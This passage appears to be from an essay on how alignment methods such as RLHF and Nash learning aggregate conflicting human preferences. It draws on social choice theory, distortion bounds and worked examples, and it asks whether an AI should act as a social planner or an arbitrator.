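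RLHF has two steps. First, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer pools these comparisons and fits a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone picks answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score. If A scores 1 point more than B, people should pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points more, 95% of the time. Second, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

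Fitting a reward model treats disagreement between two people in the same way as one person changing her mind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens when people really do disagree. If the data are unlimited and each answer can have any score, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

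The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add a copy of B with a typo in it. Everyone prefers B to the copy, and the same 60% prefer A to both. Averaged over the other two answers, A wins 60% of comparisons and B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against the copy), so B gets the higher score. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this is a practical problem.

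In practice a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of the answers instead of giving each answer its own score. The resulting ranking can violate even the Pareto condition, which both Nash and Harsanyi accept. Suppose the only feature is length, the score is a multiple of it, and everyone prefers a medium answer to a long one and a long one to a short one. The best fit gives longer answers higher scores, so it ranks the long answer above the medium one, although everyone prefers the medium one. Real reward models use thousands of features, but they score far more answers than that. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) proposes a fitting method that penalizes the model for ranking a pair against a unanimous or majority preference. On one dataset of real annotators, it produced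 16% fewer such violations than the standard fit.

### Why choice frequencies don't reveal average utility

Suppose a developer has to decide whether recipes should include calorie counts. Including them benefits 70% of people by 1 unit each and harms the other 30% by 3 units each. The average benefit is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a utilitarian who accepts these units would leave the counts out.

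Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks the recipe with calorie counts 73% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time. Overall, people pick it 52.6% of the time. A single reward that matches this frequency gives calorie counts a score of about +0.1, so the trained model includes them.

The same 52.6% would appear if everyone preferred having calorie counts by 0.1 units, but the average utility would then be positive instead of negative. More data of this kind would not distinguish the two populations. If the minority's loss grew from 3 units to 10, the average would fall to −2.3, but the overall frequency would fall only to 51.2%, because the minority was already choosing the other recipe almost every time.

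This example is adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). The paper also shows that the standard fit recovers a weighted average of people's utilities when rewards are linear in an answer's features and comparisons are normally distributed. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. The people who care most make the same choice almost every time, so their choices have almost no variance and they have the least influence.

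### An attempt to recover the sum

Aouad and colleagues want the reward to be the population's average utility, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify this. They note that their utilities apply to fixed answers, whereas Harsanyi's apply to lotteries. This matters because their utilities come from how consistently people choose, while Harsanyi's come from the risks people will accept. The theorem therefore doesn't show that utilities based on consistency of choice should be added up.

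The sign estimator picks the reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of each majority. It recovers the right ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Utilities in the calorie example aren't symmetric, and the majority likes calorie counts, so the sign estimator would include them too.

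To test the method, the researchers simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs. The researchers calculated everyone's utilities from these probabilities, treated the average as the correct reward, and then gave each method only a sample of choices.

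Each reward is a list of weights on features, so the angle between two rewards measures how much they differ (0° is a perfect match and 90° means they are unrelated). The standard fit was 63° from the correct reward and ranked about 12% of pairs wrongly. The sign estimator was 41° away and ranked about 8% wrongly. The simulated people's preferences weren't symmetric, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some asymmetry. But a language model supplied all the preferences, so the test shows how well the methods recover an average, not what real people want.

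### How much welfare can the missing information cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in average utility with a quantity called distortion. For any given set of utilities, the highest average utility that any policy could achieve is divided by the average utility of the policy the method chose. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all the utilities that could have produced the observed comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility, whichever of these utilities are the true ones.

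They assumed that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that each annotator makes one comparison, and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency, β. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

| Consistency (β) | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
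| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because the frequency of noisy choices shows how strongly people feel. If everyone always picks the answer they like better, the data show only the order of their preferences.

Halpern and colleagues report that RLHF does not achieve the lowest possible distortion. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the lowest possible. The only proven upper bound on its distortion grows with β².

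The method that does reach the limit is called Nash learning from human feedback. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) explains that it looks for a Nash equilibrium in a game between two policies, where each produces an answer and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. The method trains the model towards a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. When one answer beats every other by majority vote, that policy always gives it. When the majorities form a cycle, as they did for Ana, Ben and Cleo's plans, the policy mixes the answers. Despite its name, the method doesn't use Nash's bargaining solution, so it doesn't measure or multiply anyone's gains.

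### Different answers for different groups

A model can do well on average and still do badly for a subgroup. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the fact that a chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. Suppose half of all users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any fixed mixture of the two answers gives an average value of ½, but a model with access to each user's group can give everyone a value of 1.

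The groups may overlap, so one user can be a parent, over 60 and a coffee expert. The method keeps a mixture of answers for each group and serves each user a blend of their groups' mixtures. After each comparison, it updates the mixture for each of the annotator's groups. With enough comparisons, the limit in the table applies to every group at once, measured against the best single mixture for that group.

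Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They gave the method one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare using other people's ratings. They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as sixteen different kinds of reader. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst in each run.

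| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, training one policy for everyone raised the average but left several subgroups worse off than random choice would have. Both studies are small and use only a handful of fixed options, and the researchers had seen some of the coffee data before they chose the groups. The method also can't resolve a conflict over something people have to share. It could give Ana and Ben different recipes, but it couldn't give each of them all 100 hours or run two timetables on one bus route.

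### A randomly chosen annotator decides

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how standard RLHF affects each person instead of the average. It assumes that people's utilities are linear in the features of an answer, and that the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its fitted reward predicts.

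Suppose also that every annotator always picks the answer they prefer, and that each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every question. On average, the model then affects people as if it chose one annotator at random and did what that person wanted, which voting theorists call a random dictatorship. In the calorie example, it includes the counts 70% of the time.

Random dictatorship has a clear advantage over both the sum and the Nash solution because nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Your report matters only if the draw picks you, and in that case you want it to be accurate. But the method ignores how much each person cares about the outcome.

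The model described above reproduces annotators' choices. Developers usually go further and train the model to produce high-scoring answers, and Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. A model trained hard enough would include calorie counts every time, so the minority would lose the 30% of cases that a random draw would have given it.

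Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive training rules that a designer can choose openly. They show that the combinations of effects a model can have form a convex set, like the feasible set in bargaining theory, and that each person's welfare is linear in those effects. A designer can therefore maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. They measure losses against what each person would get if the model chose between the two answers at random.

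### Training with an explicit rule

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model to write statements that people with different views on a political or moral question could agree on. A reward model predicted how much each member of the group would like each candidate statement, and the system ranked the candidates by one of several welfare functions. This was an early system that let its designers choose how to combine people's preferences, which they could do because the reward model predicted each person's preference separately.

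*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) later applied the same idea to RLHF. It fits a separate reward for each party, then looks for the policy with the highest Nash product. The paper uses the Nash product as its main objective because the product balances total welfare against large differences between the parties. Replacing the product with the average or the minimum takes one change to the algorithm. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy scales the same way in all three versions, so the choice between them depends on values rather than on which is easier to learn.

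*Projection Optimization* (2025) lets each group set a target for several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One of its goals, consensus, is to bring the model as close as possible to meeting every group's target. With a suitable target, the method nearly maximises the smallest reward.

These methods give very different answers for the calorie example. The Nash and largest-minimum rows measure each person's gain relative to the recipe they like less.

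| Method | How often recipes include calorie counts |
|---|---|
| Standard reward, trained to the maximum | Always |
| Sign estimator | Always |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Always |
| Random dictatorship | 70% |
| Nash solution | 70% |
| Largest minimum | 75% |
| Equal-weight sum | Never |

If the minority's loss were 100 units instead of 3, only the largest-minimum row would change. It would become 99%, because a few recipes without the counts would then bring the minority level with the majority. The first three methods follow the majority, and the sum goes against it.

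A designer who can't decide between rules could train several policies and choose later. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) proposes algorithms that build a small set of policies, called a portfolio, for the family of rules that runs from the sum through the Nash product to the minimum. For every rule in the family, at least one policy in the portfolio scores close to the best possible under that rule.

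In the original problem with Ana and Ben, a portfolio can be very small. A policy's score is the average gain under the sum rule, the geometric mean of the gains under the Nash product, the smaller gain under the minimum rule, and the corresponding mean under the rules between them. The even split alone reaches at least 67% of the best score under every rule. With two policies, one giving Ana 25 hours and the other giving her 75, the better of the two always reaches at least 83%. These figures assume that Ben's hour counts three times as much as Ana's. A portfolio helps when people are unsure which rule to use, but not when they are unsure how to compare Ana's hours with Ben's, and somebody still has to pick one of its policies before the AI can act.

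### Do learned rewards have a scale and a zero?

The Nash solution needs a zero point for each person, but Bradley–Terry rewards don't have one because the model uses only differences between scores. Suppose answer X has a reward of 1 for Ana and 4 for Ben, and answer Y has a reward of 2 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben. The product of their rewards is 4 for X and 5 for Y, so the Nash product favours Y. Adding 10 to all of Ana's rewards changes no predicted choice, but the products become 44 and 30, so the Nash product now favours X. The sum of their rewards is higher for X both before and after the change.

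*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the welfare rules that each kind of utility information allows. If only the units of people's utilities can be compared, the only option is to add the utilities. The sum of logarithms, which ranks policies the same way as the Nash product, is possible only when utilities have a meaningful zero. Comparisons between answers don't determine that zero, so the developer has to choose it. The zero could be the utility of the untrained model's answer, of a random choice between two answers, or of having no assistant at all, and the choice can change the resulting policy.

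Distortion also depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. If the best policy gives people an average utility of 0.8 and the chosen one gives them 0.4, the ratio is 2. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities reduces it to 1.29, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Adding up people's utilities requires a common unit. Bradley–Terry rewards have one, since a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring response, but the size of the gap depends on how consistently the person chooses. If Ana and Ben care equally but she hurries through the comparisons and he takes his time, his reward gaps will be larger than hers. The sign estimator's target and the distortion limits both assume that everyone is equally consistent for a given difference in utility. That is an assumption about how people's utilities compare, and it can't be checked with the comparison data.

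Learning each person's preferences in detail doesn't supply a common unit either. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant roughly 40 questions about what a transplant system should achieve. The answers leave each person's unit arbitrary, so the researchers rescaled the weights each person places on the system's goals to a fixed total. They then combined the participants' utilities and designed an allocation policy around the result. On that combined utility, the current US policy reaches 66% of the best score possible with hindsight, and theirs reaches 95%. A different rescaling could change both percentages.

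A designer who wants to maximize the Nash product or the minimum also needs to know how preferences differ between people, and one comparison per person can't show this. Halpern and colleagues describe two answers that people choose equally often. Everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Summing utilities gives the same result in both cases, but a rule that depends on how gains are spread does not. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell the cases apart, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. For example, indifferent people will often change their answer when asked again, while people with a strong preference rarely will. Developers who keep only a pool of anonymous labels lose this information, even if they asked each person many questions.

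## Should the AI act as a social planner or as an arbitrator?

Even a developer who knows exactly what each person wants has to decide whether the AI should act as a social planner or an arbitrator. A social planner ranks outcomes by how good they are overall and picks the best one, while an arbitrator looks for terms that the people involved have reason to accept. The weighted sum seems to suit planners and the Nash solution arbitrators, but the two roles also depend on different facts about the people the AI serves.

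### What each role requires

A planner often has to decide whether one person's gain justifies another's loss, so it needs a standard for comparing the two and the authority to impose the loss. A city council that closes a street to cars has both. It can explain how it weighed residents' quiet against drivers' time, and drivers have to obey even if they disagree.

An arbitrator doesn't need a standard for comparing one person's welfare with another's, and it gets its authority from the people who ask it to settle their dispute. But those people must be identifiable. They also need a fallback that would actually occur without a deal, and terms that each of them prefers to that fallback. If one party has no real choice but to accept, its acceptance is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

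Soon after Nash's paper, game theorists began to treat bargaining solutions as tools for arbitrators. Raiffa's *Arbitration Schemes for Generalized Two-Person Games* (1952) studied rules that an arbitrator could use in conflicts between two people. Raiffa also proposed the rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky later derived from axioms. Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) treated an arbitration scheme as a function that assigns one outcome to every two-person conflict, so an arbitrator who adopts one chooses the rule before hearing the case. Nash's axioms mean something different for an arbitrator. Nash used symmetry to express the two bargainers' equal skill, whereas an arbitrator adopts it to be impartial.

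Calling an AI an arbitrator leaves open how much it may do. Fuller notes in *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator* that almost since labour arbitration began, people had disagreed about the role of labour arbitrators, including the limits arbitrators should impose on themselves.

### A fair bargain can be a bad social choice

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 to using bargaining solutions as ethical standards. Where unemployment is high, workers may accept very low wages and bad conditions because they would starve without a job. Even if the contract divides its benefits evenly, it can still exploit the worker because the worker's bargaining position was poor.

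Suppose the employer has 100 without the contract, the worker has 0, and the contract creates another 20 to share. If both care only about their expected amount, the Nash solution gives each 10, so they end up with 110 and 10. Sen (1999) describes social choice theory as a general approach to evaluating alternative social possibilities, including assessing inequality and poverty. On that approach, the gap between 110 and 10 matters, but an arbitrator considers only the equal gains.

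An arbitrator can reply that the worker is better off with the contract than without it, and that somebody else created the fallback. This is a good reply from a person who controls only the contract. It is weaker from an AI that could also find the worker another job, because the fallback then depends partly on the AI's choices. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, asks how we should assess agreements that end a conflict but are lopsided or compromise the parties' moral principles. He calls this a hard philosophical problem and says he has no solution.

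Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* argues that in family bargaining, someone who attaches little importance to her own well-being tends to get a worse deal. The Nash solution's scale invariance protects her if she only understates how much each hour of the AI's help is worth to her. But if Ana has learned to think that wanting more than 20 hours would be selfish, and says further hours are worth nothing to her, the Nash solution gives her 20 of the 100 hours and Ben 80.

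### Either role can use either formula

Trockel (2005) notes that we can see the Nash solution as the choice of a social planner who ranks combinations of utilities by their product. Any fairness in the solution must then be implicit in the planner's preferences. For example, Nakamura and Kaneko rank outcomes for a whole society by the product of people's gains from a common bad state, and nobody has to agree to the result.

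People can also bargain over the weights in a utilitarian sum. The two parties in Critch's model could negotiate how much their shared machine should prioritise each of them, although the agreed weights would later shift if their beliefs differed. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 hours, and each one's utility is the square root of the hours they receive. Equal weights give them 50 hours each, while giving Ana twice Ben's weight gives her 80 hours and him 20. Negotiating the weights therefore amounts to negotiating the hours, and the final weights only reflect the deal they made.

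To tell whether an AI is acting as a social planner or an arbitrator, we have to ask where the weights in its formula came from and what happens if somebody refuses the result, because the formula alone doesn't show this.

Parties who agree to arbitration may still disagree about which bargaining solution to use. In Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on interacting AI systems, one side may consider the Nash solution fair while the other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Baumann also notes that the best way for individuals to cooperate may be to create an institution that acts as a planner, so a planner's authority can come from a bargain.

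### The case for a planner

A planner can take account of people who have nothing to bargain with. A young child or a patient in a coma can't make demands or threaten to leave, but a planner can still give full weight to what happens to them.

A planner can also act when a small loss to one person would prevent a much larger loss to another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against building an AI to maximise humanity's combined preferences, but they accept that some comparisons between people are intuitive. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness should count for more than the inconvenience. An arbitrator would need the person refusing the mask to agree, and someone who cares only about his own comfort has no reason to agree without compensation.

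Planners can also change people's incentives. Baumann simulated games in which each player is tempted to defect although everyone does better if all cooperate. He added a planning agent that could hand out extra rewards and penalties to maximise the players' total reward. Players that would otherwise have learned to defect mostly learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after he switched the planner off, but in others they cooperated only while it kept intervening.

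This planner had a ready-made standard because all the rewards were numbers it could add up. It also had authority because the players couldn't refuse its penalties. Such a standard and such authority are the hardest things to supply outside a simulation.

### The case for an arbitrator

Critch starts from the fact that a shared AI's rule matters only if the AI exists. If two parties can't agree on a policy, they may get separate systems instead. A couple might end up with two household robots working against each other. Two countries might enter an arms race, with less time to make sure their systems are safe.

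Suppose separate assistants would give Ana and Ben 30 hours each, while a shared one would give them 100 hours to divide. Suppose also that we can compare their gains, and that an hour does Ben three times as much good as it does Ana.

| Arrangement | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, largest sum | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Shared, largest sum that leaves nobody worse off | 30 | 70 | 240 |
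| Shared, Nash solution | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Separate assistants | 30 | 30 | 120 |

Ana will refuse the first arrangement, so a utilitarian who insists on it will get 120 rather than 300. Even someone who cares only about total welfare therefore has a reason to respect the fallback. The second arrangement has a higher total than the Nash solution, but Ana gains nothing from it, so even a minor inconvenience from sharing would make her leave.

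Critch's argument supports any rule that makes everyone better off than they would be on their own, not just the Nash solution. It protects only those who can stop the shared system from being built or can leave it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a broader worry about power. They think no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner for all humanity has an incentive to do so, because developers need investors and answer to their own governments. A planner that claimed to be impartial would be more likely to impose "a tyranny of creator values". They also argue that planning for everyone would take far more information and computation than letting many people and systems decide separately. That objection applies to an AI that plans a whole economy, but not to one that divides 100 hours between two people.

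Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles and that stakeholders have negotiated, either for each system or for a whole class of systems. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect negotiating such norms to be much easier than agreeing on a single scale for everyone's gains and losses. An AI also needs less information to comply with a limited set of norms than to infer the preferences of everyone it affects.

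When people can't agree, each party can often run its own AI, which has little downside if the systems barely affect anyone else. In other cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would agree to. But nobody has consented to a hypothetical agreement, and someone has to predict what people would agree to. That prediction may depend on the same disputed views about fairness that the negotiation was supposed to settle.

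Role norms also leave some questions unanswered. A shared assistant can't work out how to divide 100 hours from the norm "be fair to both owners" alone, so it still needs a rule, such as the Nash bargaining solution or maximizing the sum of the owners' utilities.

Sen's objection also applies to negotiated norms, since stakeholders may have very unequal power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that mutual benefit isn't enough, and that the norms should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This is a good answer to the case of the exploited worker, but it makes the norms depend more on a moral standard and less on actual bargaining.

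### Three cases

The case for each role depends on facts that vary from one AI to another.

| | Household assistant | Hospital | AI whose decisions affect everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the parties? | Known to each other | New patients keep arriving | Billions of people, some not yet born |
| Can each of them refuse? | Usually | Rarely | No |
| Is there a shared measure of benefit? | Not usually | Partly, in years of life | No |
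| Who can impose losses? | Nobody, unless the members agree | A hospital or health authority | Governments, within their borders |

The role of arbitrator suits an AI assistant shared by a couple. Either of them can stop using it, and they can compensate each other in ways that it doesn't need to understand. They can also tell it when one of them needs more help, so they lose little if it has no standard of its own for comparing their needs.

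The case for arbitration is weaker if Ana and Ben aren't equally free to leave. Suppose that without a shared assistant, Ben could buy one that gave him 40 hours of help and Ana could afford nothing. The Nash solution then gives Ben 70 of the shared 100 hours and Ana 30, so he gets more help because he has more money. The couple could tell the assistant to treat their fallbacks as equal. A child in the household has no fallback to bargain with, so the assistant needs norms that protect the child whatever the adults agree to.

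Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of a specialist team's time for two patients, Ana and Ben, and each hour would help them equally. Ben could instead go to a private clinic, which would give him 40 hours. The hospital can either treat only Ana while Ben uses the clinic, or treat only Ben and leave Ana with nothing. The Nash solution is an even lottery between these options, so Ana expects 50 hours and Ben 70. Without the clinic, each would expect 50, so all the benefit of Ben's alternative goes to him. A social planner would send Ben to the clinic and give Ana all 100 hours, for a total of 140 hours instead of an expected 120.

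The planner's choice seems better here. The patients never chose to bargain with each other, and Ana can't walk away from treatment she needs. The hospital also has a measure of benefit that many people accept, and a public body can authorize the hospital to set priorities.

People might even consent to a planner's rule if they were asked before they knew whom it would favor. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients, and the treatment would give one of them 20 more years of life and the other 1. Before anyone falls ill, two residents are equally likely to become either patient. Each would gain 10 years on average if the hospital always treats the patient who would gain more, but only 5.25 if it tosses a coin. Both prefer the first rule, and neither has to compare their own years with the other's. This argument doesn't work for someone who already knows she has a condition that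 would make the treatment less effective, because she would expect the rule to count against her.

Arbitration is still useful between hospitals. If several of them pool their staff or equipment, each can withdraw, so an AI that manages the pool has to leave every hospital better off than it would be alone.

Arbitration is difficult when an AI's decisions affect everyone, because someone must first decide who the parties are. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes the developers, companies and users on whose behalf an AI acts from the other people it affects. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system. If only the police and the developer bargain, the Nash product leaves out the communities' losses.

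The Nash solution never leaves anyone below the fallback, so a single person who would lose from a policy can block it unless someone compensates them. If the bargain includes all eight billion people, almost every policy will make somebody worse off. The solution also guarantees each person 1/n of their best gain, but that is almost nothing when n is eight billion.

A planner could impose the necessary losses, but people have no agreed standard for comparing the welfare of everyone on Earth, and no institution has the authority to give an AI that job. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They want to reform institutions along with AI systems, partly because democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology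 changes quickly.

These facts favour giving neither job to a single AI. It could instead advise governments, carry out decisions they have already made and follow strict norms against harming outsiders. Acting as an arbitrator becomes more plausible if the parties are a few countries that could each refuse to join and build their own system. Even then, their agreement would need limits on what it could do to everyone else.

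### Mixed designs

A designer can combine a planner's standard with a protection that each person can rely on. A public body chooses how to compare people's gains, and the AI then maximises

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, subject to uᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every person i,

where mᵢ is the minimum guaranteed to person i. Suppose the public standard counts Ben's hour as 3 and Ana's as 1, and guarantees each of them 25 of the 100 hours. Ana then gets 25 hours and Ben 75, for a total of 250. Each hour added to the minimum lowers the total by 2, until the minimum reaches 50 and the result is the even split. The public body can debate whether a higher minimum is worth that price.

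The minimum also limits the damage if the standard is wrong. Suppose an hour really does only half as much good for Ben as for Ana. Giving Ana the whole week would then produce the highest possible total, 100. An AI that follows the mistaken standard with no minimum would give Ben every hour and produce a total of 50. With the minimum, the total would be 62.5.

Guaranteeing each person a minimum number of hours requires no comparison between people, but the total has to fit within the hours available. With ten people, a minimum of 10 hours each would use up the whole week and leave none to allocate by the standard. The designer could instead divide a fixed share, such as half the hours, equally and allocate the rest by the standard. Each person's guaranteed amount would still shrink as more people joined, so someone would have to control who could join and how copies count.

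Governments already publish standards for comparing people's gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* mentions the 2023 revision of the US government's cost-benefit guidelines as an effort to bring them closer to normative economics. The revision allowed agencies to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. Under its formula, a dollar for someone with half the median income could count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for someone with the median income. The Trump administration withdrew the revision in 2025, so an AI that followed these guidelines would have changed how it compared people twice in less than two years. This is a reason to make the guaranteed minimum harder to change than the standard, perhaps by writing it into the AI's user agreement.

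Another kind of protection is a narrow veto, which lets the people most exposed to one kind of loss block it, without letting anyone block every decision they dislike. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might be able to veto the copying of their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

A designer can also use the two roles at different levels. A city might allocate an AI's time among households according to a public standard of need, and then let each household decide how to divide its share. A public body can compare the needs of households more easily than the tastes of two people who live together. The city would still have to guarantee a minimum for dependants, who might do badly in household bargaining.

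Systems that combine negotiation with a formal rule are at an early stage. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues propose giving each group with a stake in a recommendation system its own AI agent. For travel advice, the groups might be tourists, hotels and local residents. A voting rule then combines the agents' suggestions, and the designers measure how much each group influenced the result. Forster and colleagues also plan to test mediation by a language model as a complement to voting. They cite an experiment by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation could favour marginalised groups, while formal aggregation tended to maximise overall utility, though the experiment tested only one aggregation method. They also warn that language-model agents can be biased towards whichever agent speaks first and that more articulate agents can dominate. An AI mediator may therefore reproduce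 the unequal bargaining power that Sen worried about.
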